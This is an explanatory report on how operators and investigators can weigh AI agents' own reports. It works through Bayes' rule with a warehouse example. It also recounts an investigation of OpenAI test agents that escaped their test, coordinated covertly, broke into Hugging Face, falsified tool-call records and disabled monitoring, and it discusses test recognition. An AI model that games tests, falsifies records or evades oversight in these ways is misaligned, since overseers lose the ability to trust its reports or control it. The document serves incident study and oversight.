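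OpenAI plans to re-run the October cases, in which its agents disabled monitoring, and to study the agents' internal activations, Help Net Security reports. The re-runs would show whether the agents usually remove the monitor or did so in a rare run. The activation study could be especially useful where the chain of thought doesn't include a reason for removing the monitor. If activity associated with avoiding detection appeared before the removal, it would support the explanation that the agents intended to avoid detection, but researchers would first have to show that the same activity doesn't appear during ordinary engineering work.

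### What an outside investigator would need

Answering some questions about why an agent acted requires examining its training, which an operator usually can't do. METR's *Updates* lists a proposal of 28 July 2026 on how independent researchers could investigate a model's propensities (what it tends to try to do) after an incident. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether several copies colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

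METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In a more thorough inquiry, they could remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to measure how those parts influenced the behaviour. This is the same method as changing one sentence in a prompt, but retraining makes it far more expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by doing a narrower one.

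METR made the proposal after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators could not responsibly repeat the attack on the real company, so they would have to choose a few decisive moments and rebuild the environment for each.

The warehouse company can't access the training data or the activations, so it would have to ask the developer to examine them. It can still save each night's transcript and files, which would let its engineer run the 300 reports about pallet 3107. The saved copy has to include the agent's exact instructions from that night. Otherwise, if somebody has since deleted the sentence praising reports with no losses, the engineer won't know to test it.

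## What can be concluded when the AI system is the only witness?

Sometimes there is nothing to re-run or count. For example, a warehouse manager may have only an AI agent's word that a pallet is missing, because the camera was off and the carriers have no receipts. She can still estimate how likely the report is to be true if she knows how often the agent's past reports were right. That estimate may justify searching for the pallet but not recording it as stolen in the incident record.

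### What one report is worth

Suppose that the warehouse loses a pallet in 5% of weeks. The agent reports 60% of real losses and raises a false alarm in 2% of the weeks without one. These figures are invented, and a real operator would have to measure them with random counts and planted faults. Over 1,000 weeks they give:

| | Agent reports a loss | Agent reports no loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
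| Weeks with a loss | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Weeks without a loss | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The first column contains the 49 weeks in which the agent reports a loss. A pallet is really missing in 30 of them, so the probability that a reported loss is real is 30/49, or about 61%. This is lower than many people would guess from a 2% false alarm rate. That rate still produces 19 false alarms because there are 19 times as many weeks without a loss as with one.

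Bayes' rule is the same calculation written as a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(loss | report) = P(report | loss) × P(loss) / P(report)

With the warehouse's figures, this is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.049 = 0.61.

The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Before the report, the odds of a loss are 1 to 19. The agent is 30 times as likely to report a loss when there is one as when there isn't (60% against 2%), so its report multiplies the odds by 30, giving 30 to 19. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence separately from how common losses are. If the warehouse lost a pallet in only one week in 200, the probability of a loss after the same report would be about 13%.

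### What silence is worth

The agent reports no loss in 951 weeks, but a pallet is missing in 20 of them. A report of no loss therefore lowers the probability of a loss that week only from 5% to about 2.1%.

The 2.1% risk is low mainly because losses are rare. With an agent that never reported anything, the risk would be 5%, and in any single quiet week the manager couldn't tell that agent from this one. Over thirteen quiet weeks in a row, the chance that at least one pallet disappeared rises to about 24%, if the weeks are independent.

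The totals can mislead her too. Over the 1,000 weeks, 19 of the agent's 49 loss reports are false, and it misses 20 of the 50 real losses. These errors nearly cancel out in the totals, so the agent looks almost perfectly accurate.

### When a second copy agrees

Suppose the manager gives the same records to a second copy of the model, and it also reports a loss. If its errors were independent of the first copy's, its report would multiply the odds by 30 again and raise the probability from 61% to about 98%. If the second copy makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 61%.

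*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, shows that when witnesses agree, each one makes it reasonable to trust the others more. This depends on the witnesses having different reasons to go wrong, and language models often go wrong for the same reasons.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, although three different companies developed them. By the researchers' measure, the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. In forecasting tests, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

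The next table applies these correlations to the warehouse, using the earlier formula for two monitors. The second model is assumed to have the same 60% and 2% rates as the first.

| Correlation between errors | Both report a real loss | Both raise a false alarm | Probability of a loss when both report one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 36% | 0.04% | 98% |
| 0.07 | 38% | 0.2% | 92% |
| 0.56 | 49% | 1.1% | 70% |
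| 0.77 | 54% | 1.5% | 65% |
| 1 (identical) | 60% | 2% | 61% |

Hossain and colleagues found the 0.07 correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones. Those small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so adding one would help less than the table suggests. None of these studies tested incident reports, where the correlation might be quite different.

Two copies of one model probably belong near the bottom of the table. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Changing how a question is presented helps only partly. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), which presented each question in eight ways, when the standard language models gave the same answer all eight times, that answer was wrong in 17.8–21.5% of cases.

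Asking the same session again provides even weaker evidence. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that repeated readings from one line of reasoning share most of their history, so an error in one is likely to appear in the others.

The manager might be more impressed if both copies said that the pallet left by door 3 at 02:10. Two mistaken people would be unlikely to invent the same door and time, but such a match is less surprising between copies of a model. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times. On open-ended mathematics problems, with reasoning switched on, two wrong answers from the same model matched between 19% and 59% of the time. If both copies took the door from the same faulty scan, the match is no evidence that the pallet left by that door.

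Too much agreement among witnesses can count against a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) considers a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It also assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is biased. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Ten witnesses in a fair line-up would almost never all pick the suspect, even a guilty one, so ten unanimous identifications suggest that the line-up was biased.

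If ten independent copies of the agent each had a 60% chance of reporting a real loss, all ten would report it only 0.6% of the time. If all ten reports match, the manager should therefore look for something the copies have in common, such as a summary that already says the pallet is gone.

### Does an admission deserve more trust than a denial?

Courts sometimes give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker. *Williamson v. United States* (1994, text on FindLaw), a US Supreme Court decision, explains that even people who aren't especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

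By Bayes' rule, an admission is strong evidence if false admissions are rare, whether or not the speaker feels guilt or fears punishment. This is useful with AI systems because researchers can count false admissions, even though nobody can say what a model loses by admitting something.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked ordinary models whether they had habits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in response to 17.5–20% of the questions about each habit, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the warehouse agent caused a fault, and that it admits 80% of the faults it does cause. An admission then raises the probability that it caused the fault to only 31% if it also admits 20% of the faults it didn't cause, but to 78% if it admits 2.5% of them.

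Some admissions carry no information. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". A version that researchers had trained to have such an objective gave the same two answers, so the answers could not be used to tell the models apart.

An admission is most persuasive when the agent volunteers it before anyone has suggested a fault, and when it includes details that somebody can check. An admission made after an accusation is much weaker evidence, because the agent may be agreeing with the accuser out of sycophancy. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) links this sycophancy to tuning models for user satisfaction.

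A true admission can also make the statements around it seem more credible than they are. In the *Williamson* case, police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's car. He admitted carrying it, but said it belonged to Williamson and that he had to leave it in a particular dumpster. He later admitted the dumpster story was a lie. The court held that judges must assess each statement separately, because an admission doesn't make the rest of a confession more believable. Justice Ginsburg went further and said she thought Harris gave his whole account to shift the blame, since he had been caught with the drugs and had little to lose by admitting his involvement.

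An operator can split an agent's report in the same way. Suppose the warehouse agent writes, "I removed pallet 3107 by mistake because the scanner failed, and no other pallets were affected." The agent admits removing the pallet, gives the scanner failure as an excuse, and clears itself of anything worse by saying that no other pallets were affected. If it had removed nine more, the admission about one would still be true and would probably end the inquiry. The Replit agent's confession also combined a true admission with a false statement.

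Denials need the same test. If the agent denies 98% of the faults it didn't cause and 90% of those it did, a denial barely changes the odds that it caused the fault.

### May an operator believe a witness with no track record?

An operator that has just installed an agent has no rates to put into Bayes' rule. Philosophers disagree about whether to believe a witness in this situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides most of them into reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists, in a tradition going back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

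Reductionists mainly argue that non-reductionism permits gullibility. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what appears to be English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but also no idea whether aliens write down the truth. Non-reductionists answer with the example of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

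Non-reductionists also argue that demanding positive reasons to believe a speaker can lead in a circle. To check Alice's word, a hearer may rely on Bill, then on Carly to check Bill, and so on. An operator who asks one copy of a model to vouch for another has the same problem. Reductionists can reply that a hearer only needs to check this speaker on this subject, for example by visiting a friend who says they have a new puppy and seeing it.

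An AI agent seems closer to the notebook than to the stranger. Reid thought people were naturally disposed to tell the truth, but a model's dispositions come from its training, which may have rewarded reports that only looked successful. A non-reductionist could answer that developers also train models to be honest. But the documented false reports are still a reason for doubt, and non-reductionism allows for such reasons.

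The stricter view also suits operators better because they can test the agent. The manager can hide a pallet and see what the agent reports, whereas the traveller can't easily test the stranger. Until the manager has done that, she can still act on the agent's report without believing it. If the report might be true, that is enough reason to phone the lorry driver.

### When to investigate

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting under uncertainty. As Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*, somebody who can take a precaution at cost C to avoid a loss L should do so when the probability p of the bad event satisfies:

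p > C / L

For an operator, C is the cost of checking and L is the harm that follows if nobody acts. L should include only harm that a check could still prevent.

Suppose that a search for a lost pallet costs £120 in wages, and that an undiscovered loss costs £3,000. The manager should then search if the probability of a loss is above 120/3,000, or 4%. After the agent reports a loss, the probability is 61%, so she should search. In a week with no report it is 2.1%, so a full search isn't worth the money. But if the agent reports fewer than about 22% of losses, the probability in a week with no report rises above 4%, and she should search then too. If a search would recover a lost pallet only half the time, it would save an average of £1,500 per loss, and the threshold would double to 8%.

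For a missing worker the threshold is far lower. Suppose stopping work and searching the building costs £2,000, and the manager values the harm from leaving an injured person undiscovered at £2 million. The threshold is then £2,000 divided by £2 million, or 0.1%. If there was a 1% chance that the contractor was hurt inside before the agent said she had left, and the agent is as unreliable about people as about pallets, its statement lowers that chance to about 0.4%. This is still about four times the threshold, so the search should go ahead.

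Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that losses can include human suffering and that their rule requires a number for it. Some people will object to putting a price on an injury, but the exact number hardly matters here, because under the rule the manager should search unless she values the harm at less than about £500,000. She should start with a phone call, which costs almost nothing, but shouldn't delay the search while she waits for an answer. In a fire, searching also endangers the searchers, and the fire service has to make that decision.

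### When the finding should be "undetermined"

A probability high enough to justify a search may be much too low to support a finding. A 0.4% chance that the contractor has been injured is reason enough to look for her, but not to record that she was injured. Even a 61% probability is a poor basis for recording a theft, since about two in five such reports are false alarms.

The right finding is "undetermined" when no available record can distinguish between the remaining explanations. Suppose the agent reports pallet 2764 missing and a search finds nothing. The pallet may have left on a lorry, or the agent may have listed it from the order when it never arrived. The stock list would look the same either way. The manager could write: "The agent reported pallet 2764 missing at 02:30. Staff searched the hall and did not find it. No record independent of the agent shows that it arrived. Whether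 a pallet was lost is undetermined."

This is more accurate than "no loss confirmed", which most readers would take to mean that nothing was lost.

Even when everybody agrees that an agent's report was false, they often won't be able to tell whether the agent lied. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to deny things that their reasoning showed they believed. Three lie detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median scores between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. A judge model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning showed their beliefs. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

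An operator that failed to keep records could abuse a finding of "undetermined". The entry should therefore record which evidence is missing, why, and who should have kept it. It should also list the checks already made and set a date for another review.

Until then, the manager should act as though the more harmful explanation might be true, without accusing anyone of it. For a missing worker, that means continuing to search. For the pallet, she should tell the client, keep the transcript and logs past their normal deletion date, and require a person's approval before the agent removes anything else from the stock list. The client shouldn't bear the loss just because the warehouse can't show what happened.

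### Making sure there is a second record next time

The finding of "undetermined" also shows which record to add. A dock worker's signature for each delivery would have settled whether pallet 2764 ever arrived, but having another copy of the agent read the same list would not have.

The manager could also have staff count the pallets each week without seeing the agent's list. Suppose the count detects 90% of losses, wrongly finds one in 1% of loss-free weeks, and makes errors unrelated to the agent's. If the agent and the count both report a loss, the probability that one occurred is above 99%. If neither does, that probability falls from 2.1% to about 0.2%. Checking with a second copy of the agent that makes the same errors would have left both probabilities the same as with the first copy alone.

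## How do investigators work when some records are false?

The warehouse manager can arrange a better record before the next loss, but investigators of a past incident have to use the records that exist, including any the system has falsified. They can compare those records with each other and with records the system couldn't reach. Three investigators did this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

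### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, but many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most hoped to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and private data.

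Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators had no reports from the agents to start from. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating, but none that did. An alert from a security tool on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in it.

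### Falsified tool calls

The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second program would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but the belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their transcripts, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in doing so. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not a person.

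At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, where the command or the result in the transcript differs from what happened. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators noticed were small experiments like this one and were easy to recognise. The chain of thought often helped, because the agents apparently did not try to falsify it. In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the agent wrote afterwards that the trick had worked.

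The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. They also can't rule out more subtle falsifications, since a perfect one would leave no trace in the transcript. The investigators argue that agents capable of this would probably have left some half-successful attempts first, and they saw none. They also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they didn't search for them thoroughly. The argument is reasonable because these agents shared their discoveries freely, but it would be weaker for an agent that worked alone and told nobody.

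Falsifying a tool call took some preparation, which appears in the transcript. An investigator can therefore trust the part of the transcript before the preparation more than the part after it. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have exposed these calls, because they were already false when the software recorded them.

Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their record. They could edit log files in their own workspaces, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these edits didn't affect anything the investigators read. The investigators found no agent that had changed an earlier entry in the real transcripts, but again they couldn't rule it out.

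Any agent could post on the message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but they had signed only 429 by the end of that day. The investigators had to find an unsigned message in a transcript to confirm who wrote it. They concluded that each name usually belonged to one agent.

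A genuine message could also be wrong. Several agents confidently predicted when their workspaces would next restart, for example, and the restarts didn't come.

### Tracing 100 messages

Even accurate transcripts can mislead if some are missing. To find out how many were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI model search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The sample excluded files, which agents had split into thousands of pieces.

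The model found the exact action for 93 of the messages. For another six it found the agent that had probably written the message, or the script that sent it, but not the action itself. It couldn't trace the last one at all. (The investigators' table of results adds up to 101, so one figure is slightly off, but this hardly matters.)

The six partial matches show how transcripts lose material. Agents sent some of the messages after their transcripts had ended, in one case about three and a half hours later. Two came from one agent whose workspace had restarted, which wiped the recent part of its transcript and its memory. That agent later wrote about seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

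The investigators concluded from this test that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate that restarts had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity is consistent with this.

If 93 messages in a sample of 100 have a matching action, the standard 95% interval for the whole board is about 86% to 97%. One untraceable message in the sample is compatible with up to about 5% of all messages coming from agents outside the collection, so "well over 95%" slightly overstates what the sample alone supports.

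The model's search could also miss a transcript that was there, which would make the collection look less complete than it was. A false match would make it look more complete, so it is worth checking some of the 93 by hand.

A more basic limit is that the test starts from the board, so it can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting a message. Agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through Artifactory, which the investigators found plausible but didn't check carefully. Agents may also have deleted some messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, because a day earlier they had gained enough control over Artifactory to make deletion fairly easy. The investigators saw some failed attempts at deletion before agents gained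 this control, but they had no transcripts from the 19th.

An operator can use the same test on a smaller scale. The warehouse manager could pick 100 readings from the weighing plate and look for a departure matching each one in the agent's transcripts. She has to start from the plate because, as with a stock count, starting from the agent's record wouldn't reveal what it had left out.

### How the findings changed

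OpenAI had originally invited the investigators for two days. They returned twice, and each visit changed their account.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Little with confidence, as they didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message and much of the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
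| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How the large joint projects developed, who wrote most messages, and that agents had falsified tool calls |

An earlier version of the tracing test led to the third visit. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and concluded that the collection held about 30% of the relevant activity.

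OpenAI had assembled those 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, and found 1,196. An outsider can assess a simple rule like this more easily than a selection based on what the company already thinks is important.

If the investigation had ended on 6 August, the published account would not have mentioned any successful falsification. The investigators discovered it later, partly because they had more transcripts and partly because they added a search specifically for tampering. A general search for deception had missed the falsified calls, and the new search found most of them. The investigators had also misread some of the board. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers.

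Hugging Face's public account grew in a similar way. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first notice reported access to limited internal data and credentials, and a reconstruction eleven days later added a detailed timeline and counts of the agents' actions. Dubach warns that finding no bulk copying in the logs reviewed doesn't show that nothing left the company. An operator's first account of an incident should therefore state which records its staff have examined and roughly what share of all the records that is.

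### Evidence from Hugging Face

The transcripts and the copy of the board both came from OpenAI, so an outsider would want to compare them with evidence from another source. Hugging Face had itself detected the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system, four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents.

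OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same account on the outside service during its own investigation. The companies had found these details separately, so the conclusion that OpenAI's agents were responsible doesn't depend on the transcripts. OpenAI is the source for this exchange, but it had little reason to invent evidence against itself.

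Hugging Face later published a full reconstruction of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions, which it dates to 9–13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its account of how staff recovered them. The reconstruction is not fully independent. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer, then matched them with logs from its own platform. It used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to decode most of the agents' encrypted commands, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the document. The actions that also appear in the platform logs are the strongest evidence, because falsifying the agents' own logs wouldn't have changed the platform's records.

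The next table shows the two companies' evidence side by side. The daily count of actions comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Point | Evidence from OpenAI | Evidence from Hugging Face | Settled by both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who broke in | Agents' stored credentials and outside account | The same credentials and account, and OpenAI's Artifactory address | Yes |
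| Busiest day | Messages peaked on 11 July | 7,677 actions on 11 July, the most of any day | Yes |
| End of the attack | Agents found on 13 July that their access had gone | Staff cut off access on 13 July | Yes |
| Number of agents and their motives | Transcripts and message board | Actions, but not the reasoning behind them | No, this rests on OpenAI's data |
| When an agent first ran a command on a server | About 16:00 or about 17:25 on 11 July | Platform logs may show the time | Not by the published accounts |

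The two times in the last row come from different accounts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server around 16:00. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that gave the time as 17:24:54.

The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from the times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also drew more heavily on stretches where agents had checked the time often. A gap of almost an hour and a half between the two accounts would be unusual, so they may refer to different commands.

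The accounts also differ on how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, and OpenAI counts 14. Neither account explains the difference, and Hugging Face would be well placed to check it.

OpenAI's report is a poor independent check on the investigators' findings. OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and drew on their work for its report, although the investigators didn't see the report before it was published. If both repeat an error from the same transcripts, their agreement is not evidence that the claim is correct.

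### A reader that took part in the attack

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or roughly 65,000 hours in total, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol, and nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

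Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, then wrote a summary. The investigators read some of the passages themselves, but the summaries alone filled well over a thousand pages. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

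Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, but it made the bias worse. It suggested that the write-up had made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

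The most serious doubt is whether Sol lied. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the researchers worry that reading the transcripts could have made such cooperation more likely.

These doubts affect some findings more than others. When Sol points to a falsified tool call, a person can check the transcript, so a minimum of 96 is fairly easy to verify. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is much harder to verify, because it would have been the same if Sol had overlooked or concealed such attempts.

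The investigators reply that reading by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. This justifies using a model, but it doesn't show that they needed to rely so heavily on Sol. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, to decode the agents' commands. A second model from another developer would probably share fewer of Sol's biases, although models from different companies also make many of the same errors. OpenAI might not have wanted to share its unredacted transcripts with another company, but GLM-5.2's weights are public, so OpenAI could have run the model on its own computers.

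### Checking the reader

Kirgis and colleagues' advice on using a model to read transcripts of agent tests also applies to incidents. They recommend first deciding which kind of error matters most. To find out whether an agent ever deleted a database, investigators should have the model flag too many passages rather than too few, since there will still be few enough for people to check easily. When investigators want to know how common a behaviour is, false alarms and misses will both distort the answer.

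They then recommend writing a rubric, a set of exact conditions for deciding whether a passage shows the behaviour. The investigators can refine it on some transcripts but should test it on others by comparing the model's labels with people's. This comparison gives the model's precision, which is the share of flagged passages that really show the behaviour, and its recall, which is the share of real examples that it flagged.

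The search for agents that considered alerting a person flagged ten passages, of which three to six were real, so its precision was between 30% and 60%. Wijk and colleagues don't report its recall, which matters more than precision for the conclusion that almost no agent considered raising the alarm.

Measuring recall takes a lot of time because people have to read transcripts in which the model found nothing. The model flagged no falsification in about 1,200 transcripts. Suppose people read 60 of these, chosen at random, and find no falsified calls. At 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the 1,200, or roughly 60 transcripts, could still contain falsification. Reading the 60 sampled transcripts in full would take about 3,000 hours at the earlier rate.

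An easier method is to insert false tool calls into copies of some transcripts and count how many the model finds. This would measure recall only for the kinds of falsification the investigators had thought of, but it would have shown them how often Sol missed an obvious one.

Withholding the expected answer from the model also helps. In their own study of a customer service test, Kirgis and colleagues asked models whether each agent's work deserved to pass, without showing them the result that work had received. They then checked the models' answers by hand and found that half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average score on a measure of consistent success from 20.8% to 40%.

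Critics object that if one model has to check another, somebody has to check the checker, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed passage is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be an unreliable agent and still a competent reader. This is a good answer to doubts about the reader's competence, but it doesn't help much if the reader might be deceptive, because a competent reader would also be better at leaving things out. Comparing the model's findings with people's labels gives some protection, provided the model can't tell which passages people will check.

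### Limits of scope and access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the agents had got into the two companies' systems.

The investigation covered only the agreed period of 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of its data came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before this period began, and they went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, after it ended.

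Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't access it or re-run its decisions. They never found out why many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

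OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The private version had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased the others. They state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

They also acknowledge feeling pressure, because OpenAI had let them in voluntarily and a harsh account might discourage other companies from doing the same. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

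OpenAI itself is the main source for matters outside the investigators' scope. It reports that a security tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

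## How can an operator estimate the incidents nobody reported?

The investigators at OpenAI knew which attack they were looking for, but an operator may also have had incidents that no agent, employee or customer mentioned. Nobody can count those directly. The operator can estimate their number by planting faults, reading a random sample of sessions, or comparing two separate lists of incidents. Each method can easily give a figure that is too low.

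### Planted faults

Suppose the warehouse manager has her staff plant 50 faults over three months by putting pallets in the wrong bay, covering a scanner or entering a delivery twice. The agent reports 35 of the 50, a reporting rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. She couldn't have gotten this rate from benchmarks, because their rates come from other tasks and usually from other models.

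She can use the rate to estimate how many real incidents the agent left out. If the agent reported 14 incidents in the same months and staff confirmed them all, the likely total is 14 / 0.7 = 20, so six went unreported. The ends of the interval give totals of about 17 and 25, which would mean between three and eleven unreported incidents. The true uncertainty is a little wider, because chance also affects how many real incidents the agent reported.

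The main weakness is that the agent may recognise the tests. Suppose it recognises half of the planted faults and reports 90% of those, but only 50% of the others. Its overall reporting rate is still 70%, but its rate for real incidents is 50%, so its 14 reports imply 28 incidents instead of 20. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

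The error could also go the other way. Claude Mythos 5 carried out a real break-in during a test. When Anthropic questioned it about the break-in, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A model like this might report a smaller share of planted faults than of real ones if it thought outsiders were watching the tests.

Planted faults are harder to recognise as tests if staff copy them from past incidents and plant them during ordinary shifts. The manager can also compare the agent's reporting rate for planted faults with its rate for real faults that staff find in stock counts. If the agent reported 35 of 50 planted faults but 5 of 15 real ones, she should use the lower rate, because the planted faults may have been obvious tests or easier to notice.

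The agent may also report some kinds of fault more often than others, such as every dead scanner but hardly any duplicate deliveries, and a single rate of 70% would hide this. Splitting the 50 faults evenly into five kinds leaves only ten of each, and if the agent reports 7 of the 10, the interval for its reporting rate is about 40% to 89%. Staff also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

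### Random audits

Reading past sessions avoids the problem of recognisable tests, because the agent has already finished the work. Suppose the manager uses a random number generator to pick 300 of the last 10,000 sessions, and staff read them in full without finding an incident. If 1% of all sessions contained an incident, the chance of finding none in 300 would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

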